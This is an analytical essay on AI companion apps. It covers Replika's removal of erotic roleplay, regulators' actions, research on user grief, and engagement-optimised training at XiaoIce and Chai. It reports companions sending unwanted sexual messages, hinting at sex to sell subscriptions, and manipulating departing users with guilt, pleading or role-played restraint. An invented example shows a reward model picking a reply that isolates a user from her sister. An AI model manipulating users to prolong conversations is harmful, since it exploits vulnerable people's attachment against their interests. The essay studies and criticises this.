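The arrangement improved things for people who had never wanted erotic roleplay. Before February, they could receive sexual messages they hadn't asked for. With the change, existing users had to choose the earlier version.

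### Blush and the romance that stayed

Kuyda promised new users a separate app for romantic relationships, which Luka would develop with relationship experts and psychologists. The company released it in June 2023 as Blush, a dating simulator in which users match with AI characters and practise flirting and conversation. Each app could have had a clearer purpose if Luka had moved all romance to Blush and kept Replika for friendship.

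In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that its policy was to disable sexually explicit content for new users and keep "so-called romantic content" behind a paywall. Kuyda's public tone had also changed by July 2023, when Kahn reported her prediction that the stigma of dating a chatbot would fade. In February 2024 a Mozilla Foundation review found that Replika still sold romantic partner status but offered explicit content only to users who had joined before the cut-off. Two people who paid the same price could therefore get different products depending on when they had joined.

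### Kuyda's lessons on updates and old models

Butterworth was happy to have Lily Rose back but worried that she would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers". In an August 2025 interview about ChatGPT users' anger at losing an older model, Kuyda said that Replika's biggest revolts had followed its biggest model changes, even when the new model was objectively smarter, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025). She compared such an upgrade to replacing someone's partner.

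Her first conclusion from this was that a company can't run A/B tests of models on users who have formed attachments. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. It works well for the colour of a button because users don't much mind losing the old colour. With a companion, the users who get the new model also lose the old one, and the test can't separate their opinion of the new model from their reaction to the loss.

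In an invented example, 60% of new users would be satisfied with the old model and 70% with its replacement. Among attached users, the old model also satisfies 60%, but the shock of the change lowers satisfaction with the replacement by 20 points, to 50%. In a test on attached users, the old model would therefore score ten points higher, although new users prefer the replacement by the same margin. The test would also upset the people taking part. Testing on new users avoids both problems, but it can't show how existing users will react to the switch.

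Kuyda also concluded that a company may never be able to withdraw an old model completely. She said Replika was still running a small model it had built in 2020, for users who refused to switch. This is probably the model that Luka trained from GPT-2 when it left OpenAI, or a closely related one. With 1.5 billion parameters, that model would take up about three gigabytes of memory, so it would fit on a single ordinary graphics card. Running a much larger model for a shrinking group of users could cost far more, so other companies may not find it easy to do what Luka did.

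Users also need more than the same model. In February 2023 the new filters were enough to make Lily Rose seem like someone else, and would have been with any model. A company that wants to preserve a companion must therefore also preserve the filters and instructions around the model, or at least change them as carefully as it would change the model.

### The Italian fine

The Garante kept investigating after it suspended the ban. In February 2024 it sent Luka its formal allegations, and Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The authority decided the case on 10 April 2025 and on 19 May announced a fine of €5 million, about a sixth of what Replika's paid features earned in 2022.

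The fine concerned the service as it was on 2 February 2023. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of the ways it used personal data, including training its language model. Luka's privacy policy was incomplete and in places misleading, and it was available to Italians only in English. The Garante also found that Luka had no means of checking users' ages. Luka had told the Garante in May 2023 that the minimum age was 18 and that its mobile app had asked for users' ages even before the order, but its terms of service at the time of the order allowed teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission.

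The Garante judged Luka's data collection against Replika's stated purpose. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. Luka said its purpose was to offer a service to adults, so any data it collected from children exceeded what the service needed. But because the Garante accepted that Replika was not meant for minors, it dropped a separate allegation under the rules on children's consent.

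Luka had argued that the Dutch authority was responsible for the case because the company had an establishment in the Netherlands, but it gave no company name or address there. The Garante rejected this argument. It took the fact that Luka had quickly blocked users in Italy as evidence that the company had been offering the service to Italians.

More than two years after the order, Luka's age checks still had obvious gaps. Users could change their date of birth after registering without another check. Anyone the app had turned away could open a private browser window and try again with a different email address. Luka had promised to detect minors from what they wrote, but the app asked users to confirm their age only if they said unambiguously that they were under 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these problems and opened a separate investigation into how the company trains its model.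 Luka has appealed against the decision.

The decision contains no finding that erotic roleplay with adults was unlawful or that Luka should have removed it. A company that handles data properly can therefore satisfy an authority of this kind while changing what its product is for.

### A complaint in Washington

On 28 January 2025, three advocacy groups in the United States, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, to investigate Luka for deceptive practices. The groups criticised Replika's marketing and design, and Encode accused the company of promising "an always-available, professional girlfriend and therapist".

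Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that Luka's adverts promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence and misstated research. It also alleges that some testimonials came from invented people and carried real people's social media handles to make them look genuine. Other adverts promised help with learning languages and managing money.

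The complaint also described how Luka sold subscriptions. According to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the groups said that a Replika would send the user a blurred "romantic" image that opened an offer to upgrade when tapped, and that Replikas suggested upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. These are allegations by campaigners, and Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment, but the image offer resembles what journalists had found on the free version two years before. If the groups are right, Luka was still hinting at sex to sell subscriptions after it had closed explicit roleplay to new users.

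The FTC does not have to act on such a complaint. Its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written in September 2024 that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". Chow took this as a sign that Ferguson might have little interest in the emotional part of the complaint. The claims about fake testimonials and misused studies depend much less on whether regulators should judge emotional responses.

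### What Replika is for in late 2026

Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 to found Wabi, a company whose app lets people make their own software. MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) reports that she remains an adviser to Replika, which Dmytro Klochko now runs. Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore* describes Wabi as a move from personal entertainment into work. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that in October 2026 Wabi opened an assistant that groups can share to plan a trip or keep a calendar. Kuyda had therefore given up day-to-day control of Replika before she gave the interview about old models, and her successor can decide differently.

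Klochko (2026) stated a new purpose for Replika in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*, writing that the company wants "to help you flourish in real life", with an AI that knows the people in a user's life and encourages the user to contact them. That month Luka released Replika 2.0, its first complete rebuild, with video calls and a new memory system. Replika's fact sheet claims more than 42 million users and describes the product as a complement to human relationships. Kuyda had already said in her August 2025 interview that Replika aimed for human flourishing rather than time spent in the app. She also wanted a ban on advertising in AI companions, because advertising rewards a company for keeping users talking.

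Replika now promotes romance less on the App Store than on its own website. Its App Store page still offered a romantic partner in mid-2024, but by mid-2026 it called the app "the AI to do life with", listed it under Health & Fitness and did not mention romance in the description. According to the software directory entry *Replika AI Companion*, the company's website had separate "AI girlfriend" and "AI boyfriend" pages on 3 December 2026. The girlfriend page listed the Plus subscription at $79.99 a year and Max at $89.99, while free users got around 100 messages. A 2026 review by Réalité Virtuelle includes "romantic and sensual conversations" among the features a subscription unlocks.

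In September 2026, Luka was also still offering help with anxiety, low mood and trouble sleeping on Replika's help pages, in much the same words the Garante had cited in 2023. It added that Replika loves to exchange selfies and role-play. Under the EU's definition of intended purpose, Replika would still be a romantic companion, a friend and an aid to well-being.

Replika's technology has changed more than its range of purposes. In March 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had designed its own AI models to talk to users. According to the directory entry's summary of Luka's October 2026 privacy policy, outside companies' models generate the companion's replies. Luka kept its own model from 2020 running for users who were attached to it, but it may not be able to do the same if an outside company withdraws a model.

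## What the Replika removal did to users: the studies

Some users, such as Travis Butterworth, took the loss of erotic roleplay very hard, but interviews with them don't show how common such reactions were or what caused them. De Freitas and colleagues tried to find out in seven studies of people who use companion chatbots. They argue that users saw the new behaviour as a sign that their companion was no longer the same individual, a perception the researchers call identity discontinuity.

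### Why a change of behaviour might feel like a loss

The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. In a 2014 experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine pills that each altered one part of someone's mind. Participants were most likely to say a pill had created a completely different person if it changed morality, followed by personality, memories, desires and perception. Other studies found that people care most about changes that affect their own relationship with the person.

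A Replika that kept its name, face and memories but stopped returning affection might therefore seem like someone else. De Freitas and colleagues propose that the user then mourns the original, and so values the new version less and may want a refund. They compare this mourning to "ambiguous loss", the grief people feel for a partner who is physically present but psychologically gone, for example because of dementia.

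On this account, adding a feature can do the same harm as removing one. If an update made a companion colder or its affection less exclusive, users would be likely to mourn the old companion even if they agreed that the software had improved.

### What users posted

De Freitas and colleagues first analyzed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They split the posts at 3 February and used language models to classify the emotions in them. Total posts rose from 93 a day to 374, with negative posts rising from 23 a day to 141 and positive ones from 24 to 60. Much of the increase in negative posts came from people posting more, but negative posts also rose as a share of all posts, from about 25% to 38%. Posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321.

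The researchers also searched for phrases such as "PTSD" and "I feel alone". They found 4 posts that mentioned mental health problems before the removal and 63 after it, an increase from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Later work has repeated this figure, including *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which calls it a five-fold increase and cites it alongside a claim of causal evidence. But the size of the increase is very uncertain because only four posts mentioned these problems before the removal. A standard calculation gives a range from roughly two-fold to fourteen-fold, even assuming the posts were independent.

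It is also unclear what the count measures. Moderators were posting links to suicide prevention hotlines at the time, and the search might have counted those posts, along with posts from users worried about someone else. It would miss anyone who deleted the app without posting. The count shows that people on the forums talked about mental health more often, but not that more of them became ill.

This comparison has no control group of similar users who kept erotic roleplay. The date dividing "before" from "after" is also the day the Garante announced its order in Italy, so some of the later posts may be about that. Posts from another companion app's forum over the same weeks would have helped separate the effect of the removal from that of other news. Still, De Freitas and colleagues report that negativity on the Replika forums reached its highest level ever, and users were complaining explicitly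 about the removal. The removal almost certainly caused the protest, but it is impossible to tell from the posts how many people it harmed.

### What users said about their Replikas

From 21 April to 2 May 2023, 145 Replika users in the United States and Canada who had noticed the removal answered a survey on Reddit, rating their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale. Users who agreed more strongly that their Replika was "not the same Replika" after the change also tended to agree more strongly that they had mourned the original, that they wanted a refund, and that the change had harmed their mental health. Each extra point of agreement with the first statement was associated with an average of 0.67 more points for mourning, 0.64 for wanting a refund, and 0.53 for harm to mental health.

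These correlations fit the theory, but they would also appear if some people were angrier than others and agreed more strongly with every negative statement. Users' comments add some support. Nearly half of those who commented described a change of identity, though they had just answered a question about it. One wrote, "I went to bed crying every night, wondering what was wrong with me."

The survey's respondents were far from typical Replika users. Of those who answered, 88% regarded their Replika as a partner, and 81% had switched back to the old version once Luka allowed it. A day after the offer, Kuyda said that only a few percent of all eligible users had switched back. The survey came a month later, which gave users more time to decide, but most of the gap probably comes from who volunteers for a survey about erotic roleplay on a fan forum.

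A separate survey of 101 Replika users, also recruited on Reddit, asked about relationships in general. The users' average age was 31, compared with 42 in the survey about the removal, and only 37% regarded their Replika as a partner. They rated Replika and seven other relationships for support, satisfaction and closeness, using seven drawings of two circles with different degrees of overlap to rate closeness. Replika scored higher on all three measures than a close friend, a colleague, an acquaintance, a stranger, a brand and an app, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika.

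De Freitas and colleagues summarise this by saying that users feel closer to their companion than to their "best human friend", but the survey asked about "your close friend", who may not be the user's best friend. The researchers got the same main results after matching the sample's demographics to those of an earlier study. However, people on a Replika forum are probably unusually fond of Replika, and matching demographics can't correct for that.

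The researchers next asked 120 users to imagine that their Replika, their pet or a favourite product no longer existed. Replika's chief executive helped them post the survey on the company's official channels. Participants rated their disappointment before answering the questions about mourning, so that they would be less likely to use those questions to express mere annoyance.

| Imagined loss | Mourning (out of 100) | Disappointment (out of 100) |
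| --- | --- | --- |
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Game character | 54.7 | 70.0 |
| App | 54.4 | 75.4 |
| Voice assistant | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| Car | 52.4 | Not significantly different from Replika |
| Brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this pattern as evidence that companions are unusually strong objects of attachment. The difference in mourning is real but modest, at about ten points, or a third of a standard deviation. Participants also rated how much they would mourn a brand at 47 points, so a score of 64 for Replika doesn't indicate the same grief as a 64 for a dead relative would.

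### Experiments with imagined updates

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with users of various companion apps, recruited through the research platform Prolific. The main results exclude participants who named a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Each participant read about one imagined update, chosen at random. In two of the experiments, some were told that their companion had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold towards them. Others were told that it thought and acted as before.

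| Experiment | Imagined situation | Mourning (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription (340 people) | No change, free user | 8.3 |
| | No change, lifetime subscriber | 16.0 |
| | Colder companion, free user | 44.9 |
| | Colder companion, lifetime subscriber | 58.7 |
| Way back (320 people) | No change, no option to return | 8.5 |
| | No change, option to return | 16.2 |
| | Colder companion, no option to return | 50.6 |
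| | Colder companion, option to return | 39.0 |
| Improvements (302 people) | No change | 13.9 |
| | Better command of language | 21.4 |
| | In love with hundreds of other users | 40.0 |

In the subscription experiment, whether the companion turned cold explained 61% of the variation in mourning. An effect this large is to be expected when half the participants read that nothing had changed. The effect of the subscription is less certain. Participants who imagined being lifetime subscribers mourned more than those who imagined being free users, by 14 points if the companion turned cold and by 8 points if nothing changed. The difference between those two gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), although a related analysis just reached it. People who have invested more may well suffer more from a change, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

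The option to return to the old companion reduced mourning by about 12 points, a little over a quarter of the 42 points that the companion's coldness had added. Among people whose companion hadn't changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that avoiding such changes is better than offering a way back afterwards.

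The experiment on improvements tested the prediction about added features. Some participants read that their companion now understood emotional expressions better and stayed on topic. Others read that it could now talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them, much like the AI assistant in the film *Her*. Both groups tended to agree that the companion had become more capable, but they mourned the old one more than people who read about no change. The second group mourned it most.

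These results support the claim that a technical improvement can feel like a loss, but they suggest that identity discontinuity isn't the whole explanation. Better language raised the discontinuity score by 27 points and the mourning score by less than 8. The companion's new loves raised discontinuity by only 12 points more than better language did, but mourning by 19 points more. Users can evidently think a companion has become different without grieving much, if it still treats them as well as before. How the change affects the relationship seems to matter in its own right.

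The experiments can't establish the order of events either. De Freitas and colleagues varied how the companion behaved, then measured discontinuity, mourning and devaluation on a single page. In their statistical model, they assumed that discontinuity leads to mourning and mourning to devaluation. A stricter test would keep the companion equally cold and vary the explanation, for instance by telling some people that the company had replaced their companion and others that a filter was blocking its replies.

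All three experiments also depend on people predicting their own feelings. People often overestimate how bad they will feel about a loss, which would make the scores too high. But a sentence about an imaginary companion may not capture what it is like to be rejected by one the user has talked to every night for two years.

### A different companion or a censored one

Many Replika users did attribute the change to a filter. In *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, Rocha (2025) studied how people on the largest Replika forum wrote about their companions. Replika's replies mixed text from a language model with ready-made scripts. The model picked up a user's habits, including slang and spellings like "yesssss", and users felt their companion was most real when it wrote this way. The scripts were formal and sometimes sounded as if a lawyer had written them, so users learned to recognise them and attributed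 them to Luka. One user told a Replika "I hate your creators very much", received a stiff reply, and posted it under the title "Propaganda from Luka".

After the removal, users taught each other how to get around what they called "nanny messages". One asked others on the forum not to "berate your Replikas" for what the filters produced. Another reassured a Replika that the messages were not her fault. These users seem to have believed that their companions were still there and that the messages came from the company instead.

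This doesn't fit easily with the idea that users mourned because their companion had become someone else. Both reactions clearly existed, and one person could have both, since users also spoke of "lobotomized" Replikas. In *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Reissman quotes Rocha as saying that people mourned the shift in voice because it felt "like a change in personality and a loss". Rocha read posts closely but did not count them, so we can't tell from the study which reaction was more common.

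Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, describe something similar after other updates. In May 2024 they collected almost 2,000 posts from the same forum and analysed 111 of them, along with 4,401 comments. Users reported that updates had made their Replikas forget names, turn hostile or end the relationship. Some called this "PUB", or "Post Update Blues". The name suggests an illness from which the companion might recover, so these users had more reason to wait than those who spoke of a stranger.

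Users in this study called themselves Luka's "test bunnies". Many suspected that the company talked about safety to protect its business rather than its users. Some objected to restrictions on adult content but supported limits on sexual images of characters who looked under age. About half the posts the researchers collected were the forum's most popular from 2023, so the sample probably favours subjects that made people angry. It can show what kinds of harm users described, but not how often those harms occurred.

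### Later comparisons

The strongest addition to the forum evidence is *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, in which the researchers who studied Replika's removal compared Reddit posts about it with posts about ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and poor mental health, and wrote more often that they had lost the companion's personality altogether. On both forums, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. The comparison partly makes up for the missing control group because it shows that unpopular updates don't always produce the same amount of grief. However, the two products have different users, and Luka took away a kind of intimacy while OpenAI replaced a model.

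*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) looks at disruptions across several platforms. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), it found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings on Reddit rose immediately after the 30 events studied. Replika's was the only feature removal among them, so the study can't show whether removing a feature is generally worse than changing a model. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* also proposes, as a refinement of the theory, that users can absorb small oddities into their picture of a companion and feel a loss only when an update disturbs several of the traits by which they recognise it. If correct, this would explain why Replika users put up with years of clumsy scripts before the removal.

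None of these studies checked whether Replika's replies had become colder outside sexual conversations, as many users believed. Users' impressions are uncertain evidence. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 22% of discussions about models mentioned a companion's personality drifting even though the model version hadn't changed. The company may have changed something else without telling anyone, or users may have noticed ordinary variation between replies.

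### Correcting a product people are attached to

A company that has let a companion stray from its purpose can therefore hurt people whether it reverses the change or leaves it alone. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analyses reviews by Replika users who received unwanted sexual messages. Some had relied on the app for their mental health and were dismayed by its new focus. For them, Replika had changed for the worse before Luka removed anything. A company that considers only the people who would miss a feature ignores those whom the feature drove away.

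Delay makes it harder to decide whether to remove a feature, because more users become attached to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people a month become attached to a feature that a company never meant to offer. Removing it after two months would upset 10,000 people, and removing it after two years would upset 120,000. Closing the feature to new users immediately would stop the number from growing while the company decides what to do for existing users. Luka closed erotic roleplay to new users only after it had removed the feature for everyone.

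A narrower correction would have hurt fewer people. To stop the unwanted advances, Luka could have checked users' ages and trained Replika to wait for the user to initiate and to accept a refusal. Willing adults could then have kept their romances with the chatbot. Forum members supported limits on images of characters who look like children, which suggests that users will accept a restriction if they can see what it prevents.

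De Freitas and colleagues advise companies to warn users before such a change, explain it, try it first on less invested users, and perhaps let them return to the old behaviour. They tested only the last of these measures. It suits a change that was merely unpopular, but a company can't offer it if the old behaviour was dangerous. They also suggest reassuring users that the companion's identity will not be affected, which may be untrue if a correction changes how the companion treats people. A plain warning would at least have spared Butterworth from learning of the change through Lily Rose's refusals.

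Delivering the refusal in the company's own name may help. Users on Replika's forum could already tell Luka's voice from their companion's, and a clearly marked company message might let them keep believing that the companion had not rejected them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the marked messages could be just as unwelcome. A Replika can also apologise for a filter that Luka controls, but Lange (2026) points out that when a company's decision breaks a user's trust, the user can't make peace with the company by talking to the companion.

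The company usually also stands to lose income by correcting the problem. Users who mourned the old Replika also wanted refunds, and those who had invested most may have been hurt most. A company can then defend a profitable feature by pointing to the distress that removing it would cause, even if the company created much of the attachment by selling the feature. Regulators who hear this argument should ask when the company first knew about the problem and how many users it has signed up since.

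## XiaoIce and Chai: making engagement the training target

Luka trained Replika partly on replies that users had marked with a thumbs up. Microsoft and the start-up Chai Research instead measured how long people kept talking. Both of these companies published papers on their methods, so readers can trace how a commercial measure of users' behaviour influenced a chatbot's replies.

### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

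Microsoft launched XiaoIce (Chinese for "Little Ice") in May 2014 with the character of a teenage girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its main design goal as being a companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. Progress towards that goal is hard to measure, because a chat has no task that the program can complete or fail. The team chose to measure the average number of conversation turns per session (CPS), where a turn is roughly one message and its reply. For example, sessions of 4, 15 and 50 turns give a CPS of 23.

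XiaoIce's conversations averaged 5 turns at launch and 23 by mid-2016. The average was still 23 in July 2018, after the number of subscribed users had grown from 150 million to 660 million. Zhou and colleagues put the average at 1 to 3 turns for digital assistants and, based on their own study, 9 for conversations between people.

Developers can easily inflate such a measure. A bot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may prolong a conversation while the user tries to explain, but few people will talk to it again. The XiaoIce team therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and also counted active users. The longer period gave them a reason to keep skills such as controlling the lights, which shorten a session but might make users trust XiaoIce more. Averaging over months penalises a bot that bores people, but a user who talks to it every night instead of sleeping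 or seeing friends still raises the average for as long as the habit lasts.

The longest recorded conversation with XiaoIce lasted 29 and a half hours and 7,151 turns. An earlier paper, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), treats such long sessions as proof of XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives. Zhou and colleagues report the same record but add that they had limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health. They also warn that people might become addicted to a personality more perfect than any human's, and say that XiaoIce could never replace a human companion.

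XiaoIce's formal design used CPS as the reward. At each turn, the system observes the state of the conversation, picks a skill and a reply, and receives a reward from the user's response. The best policy is the one with the highest expected CPS. In practice, people did much of the optimising. The team worked by trial and error, released a new skill almost every week, and left training all the parts together for future work. One of the most popular skills, "Comforting me for 33 days", starts when the system detects very negative feelings, and it had run in more than 50 million sessions. Comforting a sad user probably lengthens the conversation, so raising CPS could seem the same as serving XiaoIce's purpose.

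### XiaoIce as a business

In July 2020 Microsoft announced that it would turn XiaoIce into an independent company. Microsoft said one aim was faster "commercialization", according to Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020). Microsoft kept a small share, and the staff shrank by two thirds, according to Caixin Global's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020).

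The new company earned money from the technology behind the conversations before it earned much from the companions. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* reports that by the end of 2020 it had made more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) from business contracts for services such as voice assistants and financial analysis. The 2018 paper had already described how a companion could also make money through advertising. XiaoIce's Japanese version sent users grocery coupons when it detected a need during a chat, and the paper reports that more people acted on them than on ordinary advertising campaigns.

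In August 2020 the company let users design their own virtual partner. Users earned points by interacting, which unlocked features such as virtual holidays, and they exchanged tips on reaching the highest "intimacy" level of three hearts (Chen, 2021). Li Di, the chief executive and one of the designers who had published the measure, now told the press that 23 exchanges was longer than the average interaction between humans. He said that use peaked between 11pm and 1am and that XiaoIce was "always better than lying in bed staring at the ceiling". The paper he co-wrote had suggested that XiaoIce should send people to bed if they tried to start a long conversation at two in the morning.

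In June 2023, the company added AI copies of social media influencers to its X Eva app and planned 300 of them, according to TechNode's *Xiaoice announces first batch of operational AI clones* (2023). By mid-2024, X Eva was the most popular companion app in China. Feng, in *China's AI giants cosy up to virtual companions*, reports that apps like it charged for extras such as faster replies.

XiaoIce was a companion from the start, so its stated purpose changed less than Replika's. The messaging app QQ removed it in 2017 and WeChat did so in 2019, after it had produced sexual and political replies in several well-publicised cases. The company built a large output filter, which Li admitted made the bot "dumber". Some long-term fans felt betrayed, and one told Sixth Tone that "we were used as tools to make her smart". *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that under Chinese rules in force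 since July 2026, no service may have "replacing social interaction" as an objective.

### How Chai turned behaviour into a reward

Chai's app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its main measure, mean conversation length, is almost the same as CPS, but Chai went further than Microsoft by using it to choose individual replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method.

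Chai's researchers began with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversation had made its replies bland. Paying people to judge which replies were engaging would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took the labels from what users did. A reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least one more message, a threshold the researchers later raised to two. Another label recorded whether the user had pressed the button for a different reply. A third used ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The data came from 50 million partial conversations.

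With these labels the team trained a reward model, based on the small language model GPT-2, to estimate

R(reply) = P(the reply counts as engaging | the reply and the conversation before it).

For each message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies. The reward model scored all four, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This changed what users read without changing the chatbot model.

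Under the two-message rule, the last two replies in every conversation count as failures, regardless of content. A final reply that wishes a tired user good night or persuades a lonely user to phone a friend gets the same label as one that bores the user into leaving.

Chai tested the method by giving random groups of users the chatbot with or without a reward model. It measured conversation length over about twelve hours, then ran longer tests of the promising versions on groups of at least 10,000 new users. New users had no earlier version to miss, so these tests avoided the problem that Kuyda later described with attached users. After 30 days, the results compared with having no reward model were:

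| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The percentages for retention (the share of users still using the app) are relative. If 10% of users would otherwise have stayed for 30 days, a 30.3% increase means that about 13% stayed. The largest gain in conversation length in any test was 70%.

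The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that people disliked kept about twice as many extra users as prolonging the conversation. With error margins of about 4.5 points, that difference is probably real, but the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be chance. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even to Irvine and colleagues' own commercial goal of bringing people back.

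Computing costs limited how far Chai took the method, and it stayed with four candidate replies. Choosing from 16 instead lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but generating four times as many replies costs about four times as much. Each second of delay in replying also shortened conversations by about 3%.

The paper also shows how longer conversations could lead to sales. Users who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and on the day the researchers examined, there was a spike in conversations of exactly that length. A more engaging chatbot brings more users to the limit, after which they have to subscribe to keep talking that day. Irvine and colleagues don't give this as a reason for their work.

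They also didn't measure whether users felt better. They assumed that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it. The star ratings were their closest measure of how users felt, but users gave 84% of rated replies the full four stars, and reward models trained on ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

Chai released its models, code and anonymised user conversations with the paper. It also planned a "fly-wheel", in which it would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. This would train the chatbot itself to favour longer conversations. By 2025 the app carried adverts as well as selling premium features, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The adverts meant that extra messages from free users could bring in money too.

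### An example with four replies

Suppose a companion's stated aim is emotional support and it selects replies as Chai did. Late at night, a user writes that she has argued with her sister, and that she will get some sleep and ring her tomorrow. The chatbot produces four candidate replies. The numbers are invented, and the ratings are what a counsellor might give.

| Candidate reply | Predicted chance of two more messages | Support, out of 10 |
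| --- | --- | --- |
| "That sounds like a good plan. Sleep well." | 20% | 9 |
| "I'm sorry. Do you know what you want to tell her?" | 55% | 8 |
| "Families are hard." | 30% | 4 |
| "She'll never understand you like I do. There's something I've been hiding from you." | 80% | 1 |

The user sees the last reply, which keeps her awake and turns her against her sister. It may not help to also predict whether she will ask for a different reply, because she probably wants to know what the chatbot has been hiding.

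Selection can make a rare kind of reply common without anyone at the company having to write or even read one. Say the chatbot writes something like the fourth reply 5% of the time, and that such replies always get the highest score. The chance that at least one of four candidates is of this kind, and so gets shown to the user, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If the company then retrained the chatbot to imitate the selected replies, it would write this kind 18.5% of the time, and selecting from four candidates again would raise the rate users see to 56%.

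### What happens when users say goodbye

A reward for continued conversation matters most when the user is about to leave. The farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues examined that moment on six of the most popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each app and classified the replies by hand.

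| App | Manipulative replies | Adverts | Paid extras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The widely quoted 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Roughly one in eight implied that the user couldn't leave, for instance by describing the character grabbing their arm.

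Most conversations don't contain a goodbye. In three other sets, between 12% and 23% of conversations did, rising to more than half among the longest. Manipulative farewells would therefore affect a small share of all conversations, mostly those of the heaviest users.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published a method that rewards continued conversation. It may have changed the method after 2023. The researchers also accessed Chai through a developer interface, which may select replies differently from the app. The figures don't show that Chai's kind of training leads to more manipulative farewells than other kinds.

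Flourish is a well-being app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. De Freitas and colleagues correctly predicted that it would let users leave, and its result shows that a companion doesn't have to resist goodbyes. The reason Flourish differed is less clear. It had no adverts or paid extras, but it also had a single wellness character, whereas on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers picked popular characters at random, some of which may have been designed to be jealous or clingy.

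### Staying longer without enjoying it

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When Jessie replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The reported 14-fold increase comes from this comparison, and amounts to less than a minute and a half of extra time. The four other manipulative replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral one.

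Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, those who read the "one more thing" reply were 15 to 18 points out of 100 more curious than those who read a neutral one, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The effect was as strong after five minutes as after 15. Other tactics made people angry, and some wrote back to complain. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply to a goodbye. In three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

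In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single farewell from an imaginary app and rated how likely they were to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 after it grabbed the user by the arm. After "one more thing" it was 43, not significantly different from neutral. People who read about an imaginary app may not act as they predict, but the results suggest that the market may not correct the problem. A company that tracked retention, as Chai did, might notice that pleading drives users away, but it would have much less reason to drop the "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest and annoyed them least.

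### Whether anyone intended it

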